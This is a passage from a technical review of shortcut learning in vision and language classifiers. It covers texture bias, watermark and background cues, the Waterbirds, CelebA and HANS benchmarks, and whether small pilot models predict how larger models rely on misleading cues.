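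Augmentation, which alters training images at random, has a similar effect. Geirhos and colleagues investigated why SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images, did better than similar methods on several kinds of damaged image. They trained ordinary supervised networks with SimCLR's augmentations and got the same behaviour, so the training objective was not the reason. They note that this agrees with earlier work in which augmentation mattered more than architecture or objective. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith reached that conclusion about texture bias in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50 models that have the same number of parameters and differ only in training strategy. On their test, every strategy meant to favour shape increased the preference for shape.

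The evidence that parameter count affects texture bias is weaker. Kim and colleagues tested three CLIP models of different sizes, all trained on the LAION-2B dataset. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and can then classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo". All three showed a shape bias on the new test, but their results on the old test were inconsistent. The published results are significance levels, which don't show whether the bias grew with model size. If data and augmentation caused most of the change in texture bias between ResNet-50 and ViT-22B, a pilot run might have predicted the full run's bias better than the contrast between those two models suggests, because a pilot normally uses the same data and training recipe as the full run.

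### A watermark that signals "carton"

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a watermark shortcut in ImageNet that was not added for an experiment. Many training pictures of the class "carton" (a cardboard box) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or of a contact person there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set have one, and ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all classes.

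Li and colleagues put a transparent watermark on every validation image and tested a range of models. The watermark's wording made little difference, so they used the Chinese word for "shortcut". Their first main measure is the change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes, which is large if the watermark makes the model label other objects as cartons. The second is the rise in accuracy on images of cartons, which is large if the model relies on the watermark to recognize them.

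In the table, B, L, H and G in a vision transformer's name stand for base, large, huge and giant, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. All figures are percentage points.

| Model | Training images | Change in accuracy, all classes | Rise in probability of "carton", all classes | Rise in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 | 7.56 | 40 |
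| RegNet-32gf | ImageNet | −14.1 | 3.74 | 32 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | −6.2 | 0.82 | 34 |
| ViT-H/14 (MAE) | ImageNet | −3.5 | 0.43 | 30 |
| RegNet-32gf (SEER) | 1 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | −6.5 | 0.56 | 18 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | −4.9 | 0.03 | 12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | −3.6 | 0.03 | 16 |

The first four models learned from ImageNet alone. Going down those rows, the watermark's damage over all classes shrinks to about an eighth, but its effect on cartons barely changes. A larger network can apparently recognise a goldfish despite the watermark, but when the picture shows a box, the watermark still counts strongly in favour of "carton". Whether this shortcut weakens as models get larger therefore depends on whether the test image also contains clear evidence for another class.

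Part of the accuracy loss over all classes occurs because a watermark across the middle of a picture hides some of the object, whether or not the model associates the watermark with cartons. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, while the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.56 points. For the larger models, nearly all the remaining loss must come from the watermark hiding the object. The carton column has a different weakness. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so each image counts for 2 points and the difference between 12 and 16 is two images.

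More training data had a clearer effect on the carton results than model size did. The same RegNet architecture gained 32 points on cartons when trained on ImageNet alone and 18 when first pretrained on a billion other images, although its training objective also changed. Fine-tuning on ImageNet may restore some of the reliance on the watermark. SWAG, another ViT-H/14, was pretrained on 3.6 billion images. It gained 8 points on cartons when only a new final layer was trained on ImageNet, and 18 after full fine-tuning.

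The CLIP models in this comparison were not trained on ImageNet, yet they also use watermarks as a shortcut for the carton class. Li and colleagues found watermarked carton images in LAION too, and suspect that the correlation exists across the web. If so, a larger web scrape would also contain it.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest comparison of different-sized models trained on the same data. The researchers built their test, CounterAnimal, from wildlife photographs shared on iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and tested one small CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on the pictures. They kept the 45 animal classes in which the model's accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each class, the background with the highest accuracy became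 the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

The researchers inspected a small model, listed the backgrounds it relied on and then checked the same backgrounds in 20 other CLIP models. This is very close to the procedure for a pilot run, but without the correction step. All 20 models did worse on the hard group, by between 9 and 24 percentage points, and the small model did worse by 30.

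The researchers chose the groups for the size of this model's drop, so its figure is bound to be high. They therefore left the ViT-B/32 design and the LAION-400M dataset out of their comparison of model sizes. The table shows the CLIP models trained on LAION-2B and three ImageNet-trained ResNets from the same study. The last column is the error rate on the hard group divided by that on the easy group.

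| Model | Training data | Easy, % | Hard, % | Drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 86.8 | 73.3 | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 74.4 | 56.1 | 18.3 | 1.7 |
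| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 81.8 | 68.2 | 13.6 | 1.7 |

The drop roughly halves between the smallest and largest CLIP models, and it also shrinks as the ResNets get deeper. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, and reach the same conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy on the easy group. But the error ratio shows that an unusual background still nearly doubles the number of mistakes at every model size. The largest models make fewer mistakes to begin with. Reliance on the background therefore falls with size if it means how often a change of background changes the answer. A developer can still use a small CLIP model to estimate about what share of a larger model's remaining errors occur with an unusual background.

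Patch width may be a confounder, since the smallest CLIP model in the table uses wider patches than the others. Among vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the base model dropped by 15.5 points with 32-pixel patches and 10.0 with 16-pixel patches, while the large model with 16-pixel patches dropped by 11.1. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) also tests CLIP models on backgrounds, and reports that wide patches increase reliance on the background and that size alone does not guarantee robustness. In *From What to How* (2025), however, larger CLIP models were consistently better at separating true images of a class from misleading ones.

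Better-filtered data helped about as much as a much larger model. A ViT-L/14 trained on the filtered DataComp-1B dataset dropped by 9.4 points, less than the larger ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B. Adding more images made little difference, as moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop of a ViT-B/16 from 20.9 to 20.0 points.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on pictures of nine object classes, each shown against its own background colour 80% of the time. Training with captions, even captions that named the colour, made the models no more robust than training with class labels. They also proved that a simplified linear version of CLIP aligns captions with backgrounds when the two are correlated strongly enough.

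Backgrounds cannot be the whole cause of the gap between CounterAnimal's easy and hard groups. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) still found a gap after replacing the backgrounds with plain grey and cropping the pictures around the animals. Photographs of polar bears on grass may also differ from those on snow in pose, lighting or distance, and a developer who randomized only the backgrounds would leave those differences in place.

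### Small objects and objects in the corner

The object in an ImageNet picture takes up about half of the image on average and is usually near the middle. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested what happens when it is smaller or off-centre. They cut out each labelled object and used software to fill the hole by extending the surroundings. They then pasted the object at one of three sizes, in either the centre or the top right corner, on either its own background or a random one from another picture.

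The table gives accuracy for objects in the centre, first on the original background and then on a random one. Small objects cover a sixteenth of the image and large ones cover a quarter.

| Model | Unedited images | Small object | Large object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 45.8 → 11.8 | 72.4 → 55.9 |
| CoAtNet | 83.6 | 40.8 → 5.3 | 72.7 → 45.5 |
| MViTv2 | 83.8 | 41.4 → 5.4 | 70.5 → 48.0 |
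| Hiera | 84.5 | 49.5 → 4.6 | 74.1 → 47.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.9 | 59.6 → 20.2 | 79.8 → 67.4 |

A random background lowered every model's accuracy more when the object was small. When the small object was also moved to the corner, no model scored above 15%. Because the five models have different designs, the table cannot show a trend with size. It does show that a model can be more accurate on ordinary images without relying less on the background. CoAtNet, MViTv2 and Hiera all beat ResNet-50 on unedited images but did worse than it on random backgrounds. ConvNeXt-Base, the only model that beat ResNet-50 throughout, was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. But large-scale pretraining did not always help. A vision transformer pretrained on 400 million captioned images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 46.4% with a large, centred object on a random background, compared with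 46.6% for a plain ResNet-50.

Some of the loss comes from how the images were made. The researchers pasted whole bounding boxes, which include a rim of the old background, and the random backgrounds sometimes contain other objects that a model could reasonably name. The result still fits the availability account. Shrinking the object makes the core feature harder to extract and exposes more of the shortcut, without changing how predictive either one is. Ordinary test sets rarely contain such images, because their objects are large and central.

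The correction did work when the data covered these cases. Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of object size, position and background. Its accuracy on small objects in the corner of a random background was 54.5%, compared with 6.8% for the pretrained model.

### Why the biases move separately

Augmentation that scrambles texture stops texture from being a useful cue, but leaves the watermark in carton images as predictive as before. When Li and colleagues added the watermark, the Stylized-ImageNet version of ResNet-50, the standard example of a cure for texture bias, gained 52 points of accuracy on cartons, compared with 40 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Their paper's title refers to this pattern, in which suppressing one shortcut increases reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a theory of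 when this happens.

In *Corner Cases*, general-purpose augmentation also reduced accuracy on some images. A training recipe with several kinds of augmentation raised ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3% and improved its accuracy on 8 of the 12 groups of edited pictures. Accuracy fell on the other four groups, which all had random backgrounds. The largest fall, from 46.6% to 36.4%, was for a large object in the corner. A developer who checked only the average, or only centred objects, would have concluded that the new recipe was better.

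Changing the training dataset can shift two biases in opposite directions. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) scored models on ten visual factors. CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to variation in shape than those trained on WIT, OpenAI's own dataset, but less robust to variation in background and pose. CLIP models did better than other ImageNet models on six of the ten factors, which did not include background.

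The 22-billion-parameter model's developers also trained simple classifiers on its features to predict whether the person in a photograph was smiling, and compared the rate of positive answers for women and men. Model size by itself did not affect the difference between these rates, which roughly followed the difference in the data, although differences in accuracy between the groups did shrink. So the model with the record shape bias still reproduced a correlation with gender much as smaller models did. A high shape bias shows only that a model relies less on texture when texture and shape conflict, so other cues need separate tests.

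### ResNet-50 as a pilot

A developer who inspected a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to plan the data for the larger models in these studies would have been right to worry about the watermark. Every model that Li and colleagues tested gained accuracy on cartons when the watermark appeared, including the CLIP models, which had learned from different data. For models trained on ImageNet, the ResNet-50 would also have been a fair guide to the size of this effect. Its gain was 40 points, compared with 30 for the far larger ViT-H/14. But the developer would have overestimated how often the watermark makes the larger models misclassify pictures of other things.

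A ResNet-50 pilot would also have correctly shown that backgrounds matter. On CounterAnimal, ResNet-50 and the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B have almost the same accuracy as each other on both groups of pictures, so here even the size of the drop is similar. ResNet-50 is a less reliable guide to which classes are affected. CounterAnimal's animals and backgrounds were chosen by inspecting a CLIP model, and a ResNet-50 might well have produced a different list. *Spuriosity Rankings* compared accuracy drops class by class and found that CLIP models classifying by caption were the worst match for the other models. The small CLIP model would have been a better pilot for the large CLIP models, presumably because it had learned in the same way from similar data.

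Relying on ResNet-50 would have misled the developer most about texture, at least on the original test, where texture would have appeared to be the main problem. The later ViT-22B classified most of the images with conflicting shape and texture by shape. The error would have been tolerable if the developer had responded with heavier augmentation, which tends to help anyway, but not if the developer had used style transfer, because of its effect on the watermark. For small objects, ResNet-50 would have understated the problem with backgrounds. All four of the newer models in *Corner Cases* lost more points than ResNet-50 when a small, centred object moved to a random background.

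Finding the cue can also be difficult. ResNet-50 had been a standard network for years before Li and colleagues noticed the watermark, which showed up in ordinary test results only as a low score on one class out of a thousand.

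## Waterbirds and CelebA: studies that disagree about model size

Researchers have trained networks of different sizes on the same Waterbirds and CelebA images, which gives more direct evidence about the effect of size than comparing published classifiers does. In one set of experiments, larger networks did worse on images that contradict the shortcut. In another, they did no worse and sometimes better. Differences in training methods explain most of the disagreement.

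### The four groups and the worst of them

In the paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. The shortcut in CelebA is gender, because very few of the men are blond. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists the group sizes.

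| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
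| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

A rule that looks only at the background classifies 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly. Gender is a more lopsided cue for hair color in CelebA, where 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond. A man's face is strong evidence against blond hair, but a woman's face is only weak evidence for it, so a network that uses gender should fail mainly on blond men.

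Here is an invented set of Waterbirds results. A network gets 2,203 of the landbirds on land right, 1,780 of the landbirds on water, 385 of the waterbirds on land and 610 of the waterbirds on water. Dividing by the group sizes gives 99.0%, 80.0%, 60.0% and 95.0%, so

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \frac{\text{correct}_g}{n_g} = \frac{385}{642} = 60.0\%.$$

The same network classifies 86.8% of all test images correctly. The test set contains far more conflict images than the training set, so LaBonte and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, which gives an average of 96.9%. This average would drop by only 0.7 points if the network misclassified every waterbird on land.

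The worst group can also be too small for its accuracy to be measured precisely. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 with standard training scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. That group was the 180 blond men in the test set, of whom the network classified 74 correctly, so the margin of error is about 7 points either way. A difference of three or four points between two sizes of network therefore means very little unless it recurs across many runs.

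### Experiments in which larger models did worse

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained two kinds of model in many sizes. For CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet-10, a small convolutional network. For Waterbirds, they computed random combinations of the outputs of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and trained only a simple classifier on them. They changed this model's size by changing the number of combinations, so the network that processed the picture was the same at every size.

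Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training images. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues used a reweighted objective instead:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on image $i$ and $\hat p_{g_i}$ is the share of the training data that belongs to its group. On Waterbirds this makes each waterbird on land count 62 times as much as each landbird on land, so that all four groups have equal weight. With this objective, average test error kept improving as the models grew well past the size at which they got every training image right. Error on the worst group increased.

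Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues explain this by memorisation, which here means fitting an image through details peculiar to it that don't help with new images of the same kind. A model large enough to fit every training image can use the background for most of them and memorise the exceptions, or it can use the bird and memorise the images in which the bird is hard to recognise. The researchers prove for a linear model that a bias towards memorising fewer examples can make larger models worse on minority groups.

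The Waterbirds counts show how this could work. The background points to the wrong answer on 184 + 56 = 240 training images. Suppose the bird's own features pointed to the wrong answer on 10% of the images, or about 480. A large model would then use the background, because that leaves fewer images to memorise, and it would fail on new waterbirds shown on land. A small model can't memorise 240 images, so if the objective also heavily penalises errors in the rare groups, the model has to use the bird's own features, which work in all four groups.

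The comparison depends on two properties of the data that the 2020 experiments identified: the proportions of majority and minority groups, and how clean a signal the shortcut gives. If the bird's features failed on only 2% of the images, the model would have to memorise 96 of them, and using the bird would be the cheaper solution. (The counts treat every image as equally easy to memorise, which is surely wrong in detail.)

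Reweighting can't change this count. Once a model has memorised a waterbird on land, the loss on that image is close to zero and stays close to zero when multiplied by 62. Removing data does change the count. If a developer cuts each Waterbirds group to 56 images, the background would predict the wrong label for 112 of the remaining 224, and the bird's features would do so for about 22. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that subsampling the majority group gave low minority-group error in large models for which upweighting had failed. On Waterbirds, though, cutting all four groups to the size of the smallest discards 95% of the training images.

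### Experiments in which larger models did no harm

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, used the ordinary training objective because developers often don't know which group an image belongs to. They compared ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, two other families of convolutional network and the language model BERT, and varied depth and width in separate experiments. They trained ResNets and BERT both from random parameters and from pretrained ones (pretrained on ImageNet, for the image networks). They trained every network until it fitted all or nearly all of its training data, and used the same hyperparameters for every model in a series.

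When the networks started from random parameters, size had a negligible effect on worst-group error on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Pretrained networks did better. On Waterbirds they improved steadily with size, and going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 reduced worst-group error by about 18%. On CelebA, size made no real difference to pretrained networks, whether they were predicting hair colour or, in a second task, predicting lipstick with earrings as the shortcut.

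Other choices can matter as much as that eightfold increase in depth. With ordinary training, Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA hair colour, while Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60.0% and 41.1%. The results differ by about 20 points on Waterbirds and, in the opposite direction, 17 points on CelebA, although both groups used the same data and objective. Their networks and learning rates may have differed, and changing the learning rate alone can change which features a network learns.

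### The objective matters only if the model can't fit everything

Pham and colleagues also retrained the kinds of model used in the 2020 experiments, the ResNet-10 of varying width and the classifier on random combinations, but with the ordinary objective. Worst-group error fell as the models grew, instead of rising as it had in 2020, and levelled off near 50% on both Waterbirds and CelebA hair colour. This is the best evidence that the objective caused the disagreement, since the data and the model designs were the same.

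Misclassifying half of the worst group is still a bad result, and Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had also found that ordinary training performed poorly at every model size. The two papers therefore agree about ordinary training more than their titles suggest. Later accounts don't always distinguish ordinary training from training with the reweighted objective. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the 2020 result to ordinary training, while Pham and colleagues and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) link it to the reweighted objective.

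Earlier experiments by Sagawa and colleagues show both trends in a network of fixed size. They trained a ResNet-50 with the ordinary objective and with group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. They tried each method with standard settings, which let the network fit almost every training image, and again with a penalty on large parameters strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

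| Dataset | Fit to the training data | Ordinary objective | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Imperfect (strong penalty) | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Near-perfect (standard) | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | Imperfect (strong penalty) | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Near-perfect (standard) | 41.1% | 41.1% |

Being able to fit every training image improves a network's accuracy on the worst group with the ordinary objective but reduces it with group DRO. A network that can't fit every image has to make some training errors, and the objective determines which groups they fall in. On Waterbirds, the penalised network classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly with the ordinary objective, compared with 97.5% with group DRO. Once a network can fit every image, there are no training errors to shift between groups, and on CelebA the two objectives produce exactly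 the same score.

A strong penalty isn't the same as a small network, and group DRO isn't the same as reweighting by group size. But if having too few parameters limits the fit in a similar way, the pattern in the table would produce both published trends. Small reweighted models would perform well and get worse as they grow, while small models trained with the ordinary objective would already perform so poorly that growth couldn't make them much worse.

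### What a larger pretrained network adds

Pretraining alone can't explain the disagreement, because the 2020 Waterbirds models also used a pretrained ResNet-18. But that network was frozen, so making the model larger gave it more ways to combine the same features and more capacity to memorise, without improving the features themselves. A pretrained ResNet-152 can memorise more than a ResNet-18 and probably also starts with better features for recognising birds.

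In the earlier count, better features reduce the number of images on which the bird is misleading. If that number falls from 480 to below 240 as pretrained networks get larger, the bird replaces the background as the easier solution, and accuracy on the worst group improves. This would explain why size helped pretrained networks on Waterbirds but not networks that started from random parameters. It might also explain the flat results on CelebA, because ImageNet has many classes of bird and none for hair colour. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation and left the effect of pretraining to future work.

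### Class balancing can change the trend

LaBonte and colleagues also varied how the classes were balanced. Both datasets have unequal classes as well as unequal groups. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird, and CelebA has 5.71 people with other hair for every blond one. A developer can balance the classes without knowing which group each image belongs to, by deleting images from the larger class ("subsetting"), drawing images from the smaller class more often ("upsampling"), or multiplying the smaller class's loss ("upweighting").

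They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, with 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters. With a suitable form of class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. Across their image and text datasets, the gains reached 12 points in models that fitted all their training data. With no balancing, or an unsuitable kind, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased. Average accuracy increased with size in every case, so it didn't show whether worst-group accuracy had improved.

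LaBonte and colleagues also reran the ResNet comparison of Pham and colleagues with and without class balancing. On Waterbirds, balancing made the benefit of model size much larger, whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend with size. The ConvNeXt-V2 models showed a more positive trend on CelebA, so architecture seems to matter too.

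These results also limit the memorisation account. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept improving well beyond the size at which the balanced models fitted every training image, so a perfect fit is not enough to make further growth harmful. LaBonte and colleagues say it is unclear why these datasets behave this way, but suggest that the shortcut's signal may be weak enough, relative to the core feature's, for the 2020 theory to predict no harm.

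The suitable kind of balancing depends on which classes contain the rare images. Subsetting Waterbirds removes about 70% of the landbirds and reduces the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. The background still predicts the label 95% of the time, but the network has only about 112 counterexamples instead of 240. On CelebA, subsetting removes only images of people who are not blond. All 1,387 images of blond men remain, and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. Subsetting lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and raised it on CelebA.

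On CelebA, upsampling makes the network see each blond man nearly six times as often as each person without blond hair, and over a long run the network overfits to those few faces. Worst-group accuracy then falls until upsampling is no better than no balancing. LaBonte and colleagues trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual and found that well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent this decline. So upsampling might work in a short pilot and then fail in a longer full run.

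### A larger comparison without training on CelebA

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) came closest to a recent large-scale replication in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 public CLIP-style models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on the CelebA hair-colour task. None of the models was trained for the task, so any link between gender and hair colour must come from their original training data.

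Across all 194 models, those with more parameters had higher worst-group accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.48. But larger models also tend to have more and better training data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore compared models within 11 sets that shared a family, training dataset, image resolution and patch size and differed only in the size of the vision transformer. The larger model's worst-group accuracy was 0.56 points lower on average, and it was lower in 16 of 26 comparisons. The larger model had higher ordinary ImageNet accuracy in 25 of the 26.

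The evidence from Sarridis and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that scaling hurts more often than it helps on CelebA. A difference of 0.56 points is about one blond man in the standard test set, and 16 of 26 comparisons could easily go the same way by chance. It is safer to conclude that size alone made no consistent difference, much as Pham and colleagues found for ordinary training on CelebA. The positive correlation across all the models probably reflects their data, since the amount of training data had a rank correlation of 0.57 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

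On UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object are shortcuts for the type of car, the larger model did better in 12 matched comparisons and the smaller in 13. The average change was −4.22 points, but it varied widely between sets of models. Across all 194 models, parameter count had essentially no correlation with worst-group accuracy on this dataset.

### What the recipe does to a pilot

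Backgrounds and gender caused errors in both the smallest and largest models in these experiments, so a small pilot would usually have identified the right cue. Whether it would also have estimated the size of the problem correctly depends on the recipe. The last column below is inferred from the trends and assumes that the pilot and full run both use the recipe in the first column.

| Training recipe | Worst-group accuracy as models grow | Likely error of a small pilot |
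|---|---|---|
| Groups reweighted, training continued to a perfect fit | Falls | Understates the problem |
| Ordinary objective, random starting parameters | Changes little | Small |
| Ordinary objective, pretrained ResNets | Rises on Waterbirds, flat on CelebA | Overstates the problem on Waterbirds |
| Suitable class balancing, pretrained | Generally rises | Overstates the problem |
| Unsuitable class balancing, pretrained | Flat or falls | Small, or understates the problem |

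If the pilot uses a different recipe from the full run, even the direction of its error is hard to predict. A developer might train a small network from random parameters to save effort, then fine-tune a large pretrained one. The pilot would miss the improvement from pretraining, and the developer might adopt a correction that the full run hardly needs. Reweighting carries the opposite risk. A small reweighted pilot may do well on its worst group because it cannot memorise the exceptions, and the developer then applies the same weights to a network that can. On CelebA, the ResNet-50 with group DRO scored 86.7% on its worst group when a penalty kept it from fitting all the training examples, but 41.1% when it fit them all. Testing the correction on the pilot would mislead the developer further, as in the parity task.

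Tuning can also affect the comparison. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes networks tuned for ordinary validation accuracy. They relied almost exclusively on the shortcut when it was simple, such as the opacity of a watermark on CelebA faces. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* gives a theoretical reason by proving that reliance on a spurious feature can lower the test loss when the test data resemble the training data. If a developer tunes the pilot for average accuracy and the full run for worst-group accuracy, or the other way round, the two training recipes differ even though the objective is the same.

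Using identical settings doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same settings can leave a small network with many training errors and a large one with none. A developer can check for this by comparing training and test accuracy on the rare group. With the ordinary objective on Waterbirds, the penalised ResNet-50 scored 35.7% on its worst group in training and 21.3% in testing, so it had not learned most of those images. The unpenalised one scored 100% and 60.0%, so it had learned them all but in a way that often failed on new ones. If the pilot looks like the penalised network, reweighting may well fix it, but that is poor evidence that reweighting will fix a full run that fits every image. The developer could shrink the pilot's dataset until the pilot also fits every image, but the full dataset has only 56 waterbirds on land, which leaves little room for cuts.

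## Text classifiers and prompts that contain a misleading cue

A language model can learn a misleading cue from its fine-tuning data or, without any change to its parameters, from a few worked examples in its prompt. Larger models have mostly relied less than smaller ones on misleading cues in fine-tuning data, but there is some evidence that they rely more on misleading cues in prompts.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

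Sanh and colleagues used sentence pairs from MNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which word overlap is a shortcut to the answer "entailment". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted how often this shortcut works in the MNLI training data. Among pairs whose first sentence contains every word of the second, the first entails the second in 2,158 pairs and does not in 261, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time.

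Those 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the overlap rule than they look. In 133 of them, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning that a negation missing from the second sentence means contradiction, and still use the overlap rule for everything else.

McCoy and colleagues built a conflict test called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs for each. One pair is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". The two sentences contain the same words, but the first does not entail the second. Other templates test narrower versions of the shortcut. For example, "The senator near the lawyer danced" ends with the words "the lawyer danced", which could be a sentence on their own, but the full sentence does not entail it.

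Half of the HANS pairs support the shortcut and half contradict it, and the only possible answers are entailment and non-entailment. A model that always follows the shortcut therefore scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older models, and all four scored below 10% on most of the contradicting pairs. BERT failed on every pair that swapped the subject and object. It does well on other tests that require telling the two apart, so the core feature was available to it, but it did not use it on HANS.

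*Generalization in NLI* (2021) gives HANS scores for six sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned on MNLI with two different training programs. The scores are percentages averaged over 3 to 16 runs.

| Model | Parameters | MNLI, first program | HANS, first program | HANS, second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 64.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 72.3 | 51.0 | 52.3 |
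| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 76.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |

Ordinary accuracy rises at every step, but the HANS score barely moves until the model has 110 million parameters. A developer who tested only the four smallest models would have seen no sign that a larger model would rely on the shortcut less. Even BERT-large still uses the shortcut. If it gets nearly all the supporting pairs right, its overall scores imply that it gets only about 44% or 56% of the contradicting ones right.

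The training program affected HANS scores almost as much as model size did. BERT-base scored 54% on HANS with one program and 69% with the other, although its MNLI accuracy was nearly the same (83.7% and 84.0%).

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reports the same trend on HANS for five sizes of BERT, and finds that reliance on word overlap also falls during training. In some experiments, however, this reliance did not fall during training for two later models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA-large. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but learned from more text, still does better when it is larger. *Generalization in NLI* reports HANS scores of 57.2% for RoBERTa-base and 75.9% for RoBERTa-large, each from a single run that trained only small added modules.

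Counterexamples are rare in MNLI, so the trend fits Huang and colleagues' finding that larger networks learn more from rare material. Developers can also add counterexamples to the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs, the models' failures became less severe.

### One hundred runs of the same model

Reliance on word overlap also varies between models of the same size. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. The runs all started from the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

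On ordinary MNLI pairs, any two of the 100 models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The other rows of the table cover HANS pairs that contradict the shortcut. All figures in the table are accuracies in percent.

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | under 1 |
| Word overlap, all five templates | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
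| Word overlap, swapped subject and object | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Word overlap, passive sentences | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Second sentence is a run of words from the first | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Second sentence is a complete clause of the first | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Any one of these runs would have shown that BERT relies on word overlap, since every run failed on the passive sentences and none did well on the test overall. But a single run gives little information about how often the shortcut will cause errors.

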